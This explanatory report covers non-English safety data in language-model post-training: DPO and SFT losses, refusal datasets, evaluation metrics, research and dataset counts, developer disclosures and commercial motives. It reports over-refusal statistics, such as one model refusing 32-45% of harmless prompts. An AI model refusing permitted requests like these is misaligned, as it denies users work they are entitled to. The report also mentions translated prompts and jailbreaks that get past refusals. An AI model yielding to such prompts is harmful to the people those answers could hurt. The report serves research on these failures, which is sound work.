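# Non-English safety data in language model post-training: the reasons for adding it and how much is needed

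## What is post-training data, and which part of it is safety data?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text. Post-training is all the training after that, in which developers tune the model on examples and comparisons until it works as an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and turns down some requests. Safety data is the part of the post-training data used to teach the model which requests to refuse, which to answer, and how to do each.

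Most safety data is in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively English. But users write in many other languages, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) recounts earlier studies showing that a model may give a harmful answer to a translated request that it refuses in English. Developers can rely on refusals learned in English to carry over to other languages, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer, or they can add safety data in those languages. To judge how much data a model needs, it helps to know what a single item looks like.

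### From text predictor to assistant

A pre-training item is plain text, such as a news article, a forum thread or a page of code. Nobody has to label it, because the correct prediction at each position is the token that follows. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, attributes a model's linguistic competence and world knowledge to pre-training, and its ability to follow instructions and behave helpfully to post-training. Without post-training, a model may respond to a question with more questions, since web pages contain many lists of questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, points out that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

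Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first in post-training. Its data item is a prompt together with an answer to imitate. For InstructGPT, hired contractors wrote such answers; in more recent projects another language model often writes them. The training loss for one item is

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns. The loss falls as the model finds the example answer more probable. Developers typically compute it over the answer alone, with the prompt as context, as Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) note in *WildTrace*. For safety data this is convenient: a model can train on how to respond to a harmful request without practising how to write one.

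Preference training uses a different kind of example, called a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers with the better one marked. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The older way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps.

First, developers train a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. They fit it so that the chosen answer $y_w$ outscores the rejected answer $y_l$, assuming that a person prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Then the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each data item in this last step is therefore just a prompt. A penalty keeps the language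 model close to its starting point, partly because the reward model is only accurate on answers resembling those it learned from.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is the RLHF objective itself, reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Its best solution has a known form, in which the reward of an answer equals

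$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another. What remains is the language model's own probabilities, and these can stand in for the reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore trains on preference pairs directly. Its building block is the log-probability ratio of an answer, which is positive when the model in training finds the answer more probable than the reference model does:

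$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The loss for one pair compares the ratios of its two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

Training minimizes the average over all pairs. The symbols are:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$.
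- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model as SFT left it.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the strength of the tie to the reference model.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-probability ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model does ($e^2$), and the rejected answer about a twentieth ($e^{-3}$). The margin, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$, is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Since $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, the loss, $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, is about 0.47. Before training, the two models were identical, so both ratios were zero and the loss was $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The model has improved on this pair, so the pair's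 weight in the update, which is $\sigma$ of minus the margin, has dropped from 0.50 to 0.38. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get more weight.

No term in this formula represents a language. $x$, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are strings of tokens, and the formula treats a Swahili pair exactly as it treats an English one. The same is true of the SFT loss. Training on English pairs can therefore change a model's Swahili answers only through what the model shares between the two languages, namely the parameters $\theta$ and any common internal representations. Ouyang and colleagues observed such an effect in InstructGPT, which sometimes followed instructions in other languages although these were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This observation came from informal probing and concerned instruction following in general, so it doesn't show how reliably refusals would carry over.

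Current recipes combine these methods. Zhang and colleagues describe the typical order as SFT, then DPO, then a round of reinforcement learning. In that last round, the model may write several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above their average.

### What a safety item looks like

An invented example, deliberately mild, shows the form in two languages.

| | English | Spanish |
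|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing? | ¿Cómo puedo leer los mensajes de mi compañera de piso sin que se dé cuenta? |
| Answer to imitate | I can't help with reading someone's private messages behind her back. If something is worrying you, it is better to ask her. | No puedo ayudarte a leer los mensajes privados de alguien a sus espaldas. Si algo te preocupa, es mejor que hables con ella. |
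| Harmless request | How can I mute my flatmate's messages without her noticing? | ¿Cómo puedo silenciar los mensajes de mi compañera de piso sin que se dé cuenta? |
| Answer to imitate | Open the conversation, tap her name and choose "Mute". She will not get a notification. | Abre la conversación, toca su nombre y elige «Silenciar». Ella no recibirá ningún aviso. |

For SFT this is enough. For DPO each request also needs a rejected answer, which here would be instructions for spying in the first case and a pointless refusal in the second. Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, which covers the harmful half of such a dataset in twelve European languages. Every item is a harmful question with a refusal as the chosen answer, and the rejected answer comes from a Llama model that was modified to remove its ability to refuse. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) used a looser method in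 *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. Two multilingual models answered each harmful prompt and GPT-4 picked the better answer, so a "chosen" answer in that dataset is only better than its alternative.

Safety data includes harmless requests because a model could fit refusal-only data perfectly by refusing everything, or by refusing anything that contains "without her noticing". When a harmless request shares nearly all its words with a harmful one, the model can only get both right by responding to the difference in what the person wants. Neuwinger and colleagues produce such harmless requests systematically by removing the words that make a prompt harmful and filling the gaps with something innocent.

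Their tests of existing models show two kinds of failure, unsafe answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gave unsafe answers to at most 0.5% of harmful prompts on average, but it refused 32% of their harmless counterparts on one test set and 45% on the other. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct refused only about 5 to 6% of the harmless counterparts, but it gave unsafe answers to 11 to 14% of the harmful prompts after translation. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on which error rate a developer looks at.

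Safety items are a small share of a full post-training mix. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists three safety collections for the Instruct version, which supply about 5% of the SFT prompts and 10% of the DPO prompts. One of them comes from *WildGuard* (2024), which includes both harmful and harmless prompts, and both refusals and compliant answers. *Olmo 3* also lists a "Multilingual" category, which supplies about 5% of the SFT prompts and 2.5% of the DPO prompts, but it has no category for non-English safety data.

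Counts by category are only a rough guide, because an example can teach a model something about refusal whatever category its developer put it in. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found several examples in Olmo 3's open training data that teach the model to comply with unsafe requests. It also found that results on jailbreak benchmarks (tests with prompts worded to get around a refusal) got worse over the DPO stage. That decline was measured across the whole stage, so it doesn't show that those examples were the cause. The developers' own safety score fell across DPO for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model (from 92.1 to 88.9) but not for the 7-billion one.

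### How researchers measure the result

Attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers unsafely, so lower is better. If 30 of 200 prompts get an unsafe answer, the rate is 15%. Many of the prompts are plain requests with no trick in them, so the word "attack" is a little misleading. The rate depends on who or what judges the answers, which in most studies is another language model or a guard model, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe.

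Over-refusal is the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses. It also depends on labels, and harmless prompts are harder to label correctly than harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues had safety experts who were native or fluent speakers check their prompts. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some of the measured over-refusal is probably sensible caution. The team had already set aside borderline prompts that call for a helpful answer with some details left out, and they compute over-refusal only on prompts that a model can safely answer in full.

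Language consistency is the share of answers in the language of the prompt. Attack success rate does not measure this. In tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B never exceeded a 2% attack success rate in any of the twelve languages, but it almost always refused with the same English sentence, so a Latvian speaker who knows no English would get a safe response they could not understand.

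Studies then usually average these rates over high-resource and low-resource languages, meaning languages with much or little digital text for training. There is no agreed cutoff between the two. Krasnodębska and colleagues class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. That split is reasonable for those twelve languages, but Polish would look high-resource in a study that included Yoruba or Khmer. Two papers can both report a gap for "low-resource languages" without sharing any of those languages, so the specific languages matter more than the label.

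### Three kinds of non-English data

When a developer reports more non-English post-training data, the phrase can cover three quite different things.

General non-English data consists of ordinary tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord in Polish or solving a maths problem in Hindi, and it may contain no refusals. Aakanksha and colleagues mixed a general-purpose multilingual set with a safety-only set in different proportions, and one of their mixtures had 0% safety data. A developer who trained a model on that mixture could still truthfully say they had done multilingual post-training.

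The Spanish column of the table above shows translated safety data, which changes the language of a prompt but keeps the situation. Little is lost when the request is about a flatmate's messages. But many harmful prompts name particular groups, organizations or events, and the translated versions usually still name the ones that an English-speaking author thought of.

Localized safety data mentions the groups, laws, events and institutions of the place where people speak the language. Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm "global" if people would recognize it anywhere, or "local" if recognizing it takes cultural or historical context. One of their Filipino prompts asks why the Badjao should not be educated. The question may just seem odd to a reader who doesn't know that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine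 education system has left out. Translating an English dataset is unlikely to produce this prompt. Neuwinger and colleagues try to create localized data without native authors. A language model writes a "cultural card" for each language, which lists relevant local groups, events and institutions, and a later step inserts these into the gaps in translated templates.

Safety prompts written by native speakers are not necessarily about local harms. Of the prompts that native speakers wrote for Aakanksha and colleagues, only 34% were labeled "local", ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Most of the Arabic set therefore concerns harms that a translated set could also cover, though in less natural wording. English safety data has local content too (42% of the English prompts), and translating that content produces prompts that speakers of other languages may have no use for.

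## Are developers adding more non-English post-training data?

The number of public papers, datasets and tests on safety in languages other than English has grown quickly since 2023. It is much harder to tell whether the large laboratories have changed their training data, because few of them publish their data mixtures. Claims that developers are "investing more" in non-English safety data usually conflate the growth in public work with changes in what the laboratories train on.

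### Research papers

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) published the largest count of safety research by language in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*. They searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) from 2020 to 2024 for papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, and found nearly 300. They read these papers, excluded the 28% unrelated to language-model safety, and recorded which languages each of the rest studied.

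| Year | English-only papers | Papers on other or several languages | Second group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

Papers on other languages and English-only papers both more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Yong and colleagues call this a widening gap, and the difference between the two counts did grow, from 18 papers to 83, but the share of papers on other languages hardly changed. These counts therefore support the claim that work on other languages increased, but not that the field shifted towards them.

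The true share across AI research could be lower than 23%, since the team chose ACL venues partly because they expected more linguistic diversity there than at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS. It could also be higher, because a paper on hate speech in Amharic may never use the word "safety". A paper that counts as multilingual may contain very little about any one language. Afrikaans, for instance, appears in a single paper, which covers about 30 languages. The gap between English and other languages was largest in research on jailbreaks and on alignment, and most work on post-training data falls under alignment.

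Published papers are only indirect evidence of what developers do. Developers can train a model on refusals written in Swahili without publishing anything about it, and they may not use the research on Swahili that university groups publish.

### Open datasets

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 in *SafetyPrompts* and found that 113 of them (78.5%) were English-only. They started with their own list, added suggestions from other researchers and then followed the references in each paper. Of the other 31 datasets, 10 are only in Chinese, and one each is only in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean or French. The remaining 16 combine English with at least one other language.

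This figure is limited evidence about training data because most of the datasets (112 of 144) exist to evaluate models, and only six consist of good example conversations intended specifically for training. The figure also pools six and a half years of releases, and Röttger and colleagues do not split the languages by year, so it describes the datasets that existed at the end of 2024 but can't show whether the mix of languages had changed.

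In a later review focused on multilingual work, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) examined 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025 and found that publications increased in late 2023. The datasets in these studies cover 111 languages, but one dataset alone covers 107. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear in one each. About 90% of the datasets include a language from the best-resourced of six language classes, and under 8% include one from the class with almost no digital text. Most datasets are fairly small. The most common size is between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and only two exceed a million.

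The table below lists some of the better-known public datasets in order of publication. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes seven of them. Aakanksha and colleagues created the Aya red-teaming set; Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani created RefusEU; and Neuwinger and colleagues created MSafeTemp.

| Published | Dataset | Contents | Purpose |
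|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | XSafety | 28,000 items in 10 languages, on 14 safety issues | Testing assistants |
| 2024 | Aya red-teaming | Harmful prompts by native speakers of 8 languages | Testing and training assistants |
| 2024 | PolygloToxicityPrompts | 425,000 naturally occurring prompts in 17 languages | Testing for toxic output |
| 2025 | PolyGuardPrompts | Real multilingual conversations with models, plus machine translations that people checked | Testing guard models |
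| 2025 | LinguaSafe | Translated, adapted and native prompts in 12 languages | Testing assistants |
| 2025 | CultureGuard | 386,000 samples in 9 languages, from language models, with checks by native speakers | Training a guard model |
| 2025 | SEALSBench | 266,000 local and translated prompts in 9 languages, for Southeast Asia | Training and testing a guard model |
| 2026 | ML-Bench | Test items in 14 languages that follow regional regulations | Testing |
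| 2026 | RefusEU | Preference pairs in 12 European languages, with a refusal as the chosen answer | Training assistants |
| October 2026 | MSafeTemp | Translated templates with local groups, events and institutions filled in | Measuring unsafe answers and over-refusal |

Public non-English safety data has clearly grown since 2024, and more of it now refers to local circumstances. But the two large training sets from 2025, CultureGuard and SEALSBench, are for training guard models. A guard model is separate from the assistant, so a developer can add one without changing the assistant's own post-training data. A developer could instead use RefusEU's pairs directly in DPO, but the release of such a dataset doesn't show that any laboratory has done so.

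The laboratories are not the main producers of open safety data either. For 69 of the 144 datasets in the review by Röttger and colleagues, every author worked at a university or a non-profit organisation. Among companies, Meta contributed to the most datasets (13), followed by Anthropic (nine), but those counts include English-only datasets.

### The "culture funnel"

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, June 2026) examines public data that many developers train on and measures how much cultural content there is at each stage of training. The researchers work at the research arm of Cohere, a company that builds multilingual models.

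Command A, a language model, tagged 5.6 million items from ten datasets. It labelled each item by whether it had cultural content and, if so, which type: knowledge, social dynamics, preferences, bias, or general content such as food and holidays. It also noted the topic, the task and any place the text refers to. A separate program identified the language. In the post-training datasets, the model read only the prompts, on the assumption that a good answer to a cultural prompt will also have cultural content.

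| Dataset | Kind of data | Items with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pre-training | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | SFT | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning examples | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | SFT, by a multilingual community | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preferences, by a multilingual community | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with AI models | 23.9% |

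Sahu and colleagues call the pattern a funnel because the share drops sharply after pre-training. They attribute most of the drop to subject matter. Post-training datasets contain a lot of mathematics, code and science, and prompts in these fields rarely involve a particular place or custom.

The cultural share of the data drops sharply after pre-training, but it doesn't fall at every step. The paper's text describes preference data as less cultural than SFT data, although its totals put the cultural share at 17.9% for UltraFeedback, the preference dataset, and 12.1% for Dolci, the SFT dataset. Mathematics probably explains this, since it makes up about 42% of the tagged Dolci items and only 4% of UltraFeedback. Within seven of the eleven topics, the preference data does have the lower cultural share. A developer could therefore raise the cultural share of a mix by removing maths problems,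 without adding any new prompts.

The starting point of 65% may also not hold for a real pre-training mix. The team sampled 100,000 English documents from CulturaX and 10,000 from each other language, so English makes up only about an eighth of the sample. Real mixes usually have far more English, and they include code, while the CulturaX sample contains almost no code. Before tagging the post-training data, the team left out parts of Dolci devoted to code and tool use, so the share in the complete SFT set is probably below 12%.

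The tags are noisy. Three human annotators tagged a subset in six languages, with Chinese in both scripts, and the team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. For cultural content, the annotators' agreement with one another ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 across languages. The model's agreement with their majority ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. The categories are also broad. "General culture" includes requests for translation, and the model tagged 95% of all translation tasks as cultural, so a prompt that asks for an ordinary sentence in Portuguese may count as cultural. The gap between 65% and 12% is still meaningful, but a difference of a few points may not be.

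When Sahu and colleagues added each dataset's languages one at a time, from largest to smallest, the share of cultural content soon stopped rising, although the number of places in the data kept growing. They also warn that translation without localization does not by itself add cultural diversity. The share reaches 68% in the Aya Dataset because people in many countries wrote its prompts. A developer who reports twice as many languages may therefore have added very little localized data or a lot, depending on where the prompts came from.

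The study doesn't measure safety data. Its cultural share would include a Hindi prompt about tax forms, which teaches a model nothing about refusal, but might leave out a Hindi request for help with a break-in if it had no local details. The study also compares stages of training rather than years, so it can't show whether post-training data has become more multilingual since 2023. Its results do make it less plausible that developers who build on popular public datasets get localized content without adding it themselves.

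The team then tested whether better use of existing data could help. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages, which gave 3.1 million examples, and trained small models with 3.35 billion parameters. Training a finished model further on only the cultural 15% of these examples raised its score on NormAd, a test of social norms, by 0.2 points and lowered its maths score by five points. They also trained a base model on all the examples with the tags written into the text, and compared it with one trained the same way without tags. The tags raised the NormAd score by eight points, left the maths score unchanged, and lowered the score on BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, by one point.

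### Money and labour

Cost is part of the reason for trying tags. In August, *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Cohere's own summary of the study, described data from communities around the world as the ideal solution but expensive and difficult at scale. That is a plausible reason for developers to translate or relabel the data they already have. Cohere gives no price for its own data collection or anyone else's.

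Companies that sell data are more willing to talk about demand. LILT, a translation company that offers AI developers feedback from native speakers, argues in a post titled *The Multilingual RLHF Gap* (2026) that many developers train on preferences translated from English, and that their models sound stiff or rude in other languages as a result. The post names no client, contract or sum, and it ends with an invitation to get in touch. A seller would describe a need for its service whether or not customers were buying more of it. Taken at face value, the post counts against a shift, since LILT complains that developers still rely on translated preferences. Its examples are about tone in customer support and marketing copy, with hardly anything about which requests a model should refuse.

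Developers describe their own workforce only briefly. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The passage doesn't give the workers' languages, countries or numbers, so it doesn't show whether they include native speakers of languages such as Hindi or Arabic.

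Some of the labour is publicly funded. Krasnodębska and Kusa, two of RefusEU's three authors, also worked on the review of 43 studies, which lists their employer as NASK, a Polish national research institute. A salary at such an institute pays for non-English safety data but wouldn't appear in any AI laboratory's data budget.

Neither Cohere nor LILT gives a spending figure for non-English safety data, nor does Anthropic in its public summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5.

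### What developers disclose

Yong and colleagues also made the broadest check of developers' own reports. They looked at the top models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers, and found 24 with a system report. Twenty of these models support many languages. Only five of the reports mentioned multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get unsafe answers out of a model). The team credits Meta, Cohere and OpenAI with serious efforts, though it calls such efforts "limited in scope". The count dates from the first half of 2025, and some of the other developers may have done this work without reporting it.

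*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, states that safety training "rarely occurs in non-English languages" and otherwise reaches only a handful of high-resource ones. Large AI developers set up the Forum to work on safety together. Its members know their own training data, and the statement reflects poorly on them, so it deserves some weight. But the brief cites no source for it and gives no numbers. The statement might be based on what members told the Forum, or it might repeat the general impression from published research. If it is accurate, any shift toward non-English safety training had not got very far by mid-2026.

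Anthropic's documents for Claude Opus 5 give outsiders little information about the languages used in post-training. In the system card's account of the training process, Anthropic describes Claude as multilingual, with quality that varies by language, and says that post-training aims at the values in its constitution for Claude. That account does not name the languages of the post-training data.

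Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) discloses a little more, because European law requires it. The sources "deliberately include a diverse range of global languages", such as English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Basque, Breton and Korean. The text data exceeds 10 trillion tokens and includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". Anthropic does not give any language's share of the data or say which languages the preference data is in, so the Breton text, for example, could be limited to pre-training or could also include refusals.

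The EU's disclosure form is one reason that a provider's summary may not show which languages its post-training data covers. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the stated aim is to make the data more transparent and to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and data protection. The language field in Anthropic's summary accordingly covers "the overall training data". A provider can fill it in honestly and completely without separating pre-training text from preference pairs, or safety data from the rest.

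Many providers have not done even that. In December 2025, Open Future, a European policy group, complained in an opinion piece, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of the data behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3. When enforcement began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had assessed 39 public summaries and counted 20 as still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The lab adds that the published summaries were very hard to find. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models for which it could find no summary, including some from Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and Anthropic. The lab found several summaries only by accident, so a few of the missing ones may exist.

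Public information about safety tests is easier to find than information about training data. *Section 8*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the single-request safety tests covered Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The New Delhi commitments of February 2026, which are also public, recognise a need for evaluations in under-represented languages. But a developer can test a model in Arabic without having trained it on Arabic safety data, and the model could do well because refusals learned from English data carried over.

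A laboratory could have increased its Hindi safety data tenfold since 2024, or halved it, without changing the general description it publishes of its training. Outsiders can check for such changes only in open training mixtures, such as Olmo 3's.

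## What reasons do companies and governments give?

Companies, governments and outside commentators give five main reasons for safety work in languages other than English: misuse by people who don't work in English, weaker protection for ordinary users, a growing number of users outside English-speaking countries, local harms and laws, and public demand for national or regional models. Most of these are reasons to test how a model behaves in a language. They become reasons to buy training data only if the tests find a problem that the data would fix better than an alternative such as a guard model.

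### Misuse in other languages

The Frontier Model Forum argues from the risk of misuse in a July 2026 brief, which covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and advanced cyber risks. The Forum says that not all attackers work in English and that refusals may not hold in other languages. Tests in English alone could also underestimate what a model can do, because some technical knowledge circulates mainly in other languages.

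The Forum considers it unclear whether the weakness lies in the model, in the guard models around it, or in both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, and doesn't conclude that developers should buy more refusal examples in those languages. More post-training data may help if the model itself complies with harmful requests, but if a guard model catches a request in English and misses it in Tamil, training the guard model may help more.

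Nobody can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, so the Forum suggests tiers of coverage:

| Tier | Languages | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| First | High-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of risk actors, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources | Full capability |
| Second | Additional languages | Basic capability |
| Third | Low-resource languages | A minimum safety floor and targeted investment in research |

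The Forum doesn't name languages for any tier or define the floor. Still, the third tier comes closest to a case for training data, because a model that falls below a required floor needs some kind of fix.

For jailbreak tests, the Forum wants a wider range of languages, because attackers can use any language, however few people speak it. Someone with a translation program can send a request in Zulu without speaking Zulu. The number of speakers is therefore a poor guide to which languages matter for misuse, and a developer concerned only with misuse would want some protection in every language the model understands. Native speakers can't realistically write refusals for all of these languages, so the developer would also have reason to find out how far refusals learned in some languages carry over to others without additional data.

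The Forum also describes obstacles to writing these tests. The writers need both native fluency and expertise in a field such as biology. Export-control law may limit who can see the material, and each translator or translation service could leak it. The Forum raises these as problems for tests, but they apply equally to writing or translating dangerous prompts about pathogens for a training set.

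### Protection for ordinary users

Most people who write to a model in Swahili are not trying to bypass its safeguards. Schlaepfer (2026), in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap*, describes current AI systems as "less accessible, less useful and less safe" for speakers of low-resource languages. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, notes that before Kenya's 2022 elections, the campaign groups Global Witness and Foxglove found that Facebook had approved Swahili advertisements calling for ethnic violence. This failure of advertisement review is weak evidence about how chatbots behave, but Olofsson expects similar failures as governments bring AI into public services.

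This reason most directly supports adding training data. A developer can learn from a test that Yoruba speakers get worse protection, but those speakers are no safer until the developer changes something. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, therefore treat testing as only one part of the work. They ask companies to add training data in other languages, or to consider smaller models for families of related languages. They want systems to work equally well in general and don't single out safety data.

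Schlaepfer points out that alignment takes hand-annotated data, which is even scarcer in low-resource languages than the plain text used for pre-training. He calls for annotators from more linguistic and cultural backgrounds, and for more research and computing power, especially for safety.

Some of the disadvantage he describes does not come from post-training, so more safety data would not reduce it. Providers usually charge by the token, and the same sentence takes more tokens in many low-resource languages than in English, so speakers of those languages pay more and wait longer.

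### Growth outside English-speaking countries

India is the clearest example of the commercial reason. In August 2025, just before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told Shouvik Das of the newspaper Mint that India was the company's second-largest market and would soon be its largest. GPT-5 came with improved support for 12 Indian languages. By February 2026, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, according to The Indian Express' *India becomes ChatGPT's second-biggest market with 100 million weekly users*. That November, OpenAI's India head Prabhjeet Singh said that India now ranked first and that its user base had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). Singh gave no total, but if the January figure was close to February's 100 million, India would now have around 200 million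 weekly users.

Singh connects further growth to language. According to *周活全球第一*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that most of India does not use English as its main language, so OpenAI is concentrating on Hindi and regional languages. Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026) reports that the company is also building Hindi voices.

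OpenAI gave much the same reasons for IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, developed with more than 250 Indian experts. In a passage reproduced by LexisNexis, the company cited the size of its Indian market and the roughly one billion Indians who don't use English as their primary language. The questions cover topics including law, ethics, food and sport, but they are meant for testing models rather than training them.

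When Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru in February 2026, it called India the second-largest market for Claude.ai and reported that its run-rate revenue there had doubled since October 2025. Six months before the opening, the company had begun to curate "higher-quality, more representative training data" in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and Urdu. It reports that its models improved and that it is still working on their fluency.

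Anthropic's stated aim in working on non-English training data was to narrow the gap in performance between English and other languages. This is good evidence that a large laboratory has put effort into such data, but weak evidence about safety data. Anthropic gives no quantities, doesn't say whether the data went into pre-training or post-training, and doesn't mention refusals. A model that is more fluent in Hindi might be better at recognising a harmful request in Hindi, but only an experiment could show that.

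A company may also be willing to spend less than its user numbers suggest. OpenAI's cheaper plan costs under $5 a month in India, and the company later made it free there for a year. Google has given Indian students free access to its AI Pro plan. Singh himself described how hard it is to turn users into paying subscribers. Nearly half of Claude's use in India is for computer and mathematical tasks, and many of these prompts may well be in English, though Anthropic doesn't report their languages.

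### Local harms and local law

Some harms are hard for outsiders to recognise. The Forum notes that what counts as harmful depends on local rules, institutions and customs. In its example, an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere could really help an attacker in a country with few controls on access to biological materials. The Forum also describes an exercise by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, in which over 350 participants across nine Asian countries got language models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages.

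Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. A set of health questions translated from English may therefore leave out what Indian users would ask about it.

These examples are a reason to prefer localized data to translated data, for both training and testing. Both need people who know the place, and a developer who finds them has to decide which of their work to use for training and which for testing. If the same prompts are used for both, the test no longer measures how the model handles a harm it hasn't seen. The Forum therefore recommends protected test sets, and warns that translated copies of a test can leak into training data unnoticed.

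Local law is a weaker reason for adding data by language, because countries with different laws often share a language. People in Spain, Mexico and Argentina can ask a model the same question in Spanish, and a refusal that is right in one country could be an over-refusal in another. A model can't learn from a Spanish training example which country's law applies unless the example also includes the user's location. A developer may find it easier to put such rules into a guard model or into the instructions for a particular country.

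### National and regional models

Many governments and companies want AI that doesn't depend on a few American or Chinese developers. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports several versions of this wish from the February summit. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, saw "real hunger" for models that are open-source, sovereign and culturally tailored. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, argued that every organisation using AI needs access to its on-off switch. Michael Kratsios of the White House proposed that countries build their own capabilities on top of American technology.

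Indian developers used the occasion to present their own models. Sarvam AI launched two language models, the larger with 105 billion parameters and support for 22 Indian languages, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, plans AI services in 22 languages. Cohere's research arm released open models that support more than 70 languages and can run on local devices.

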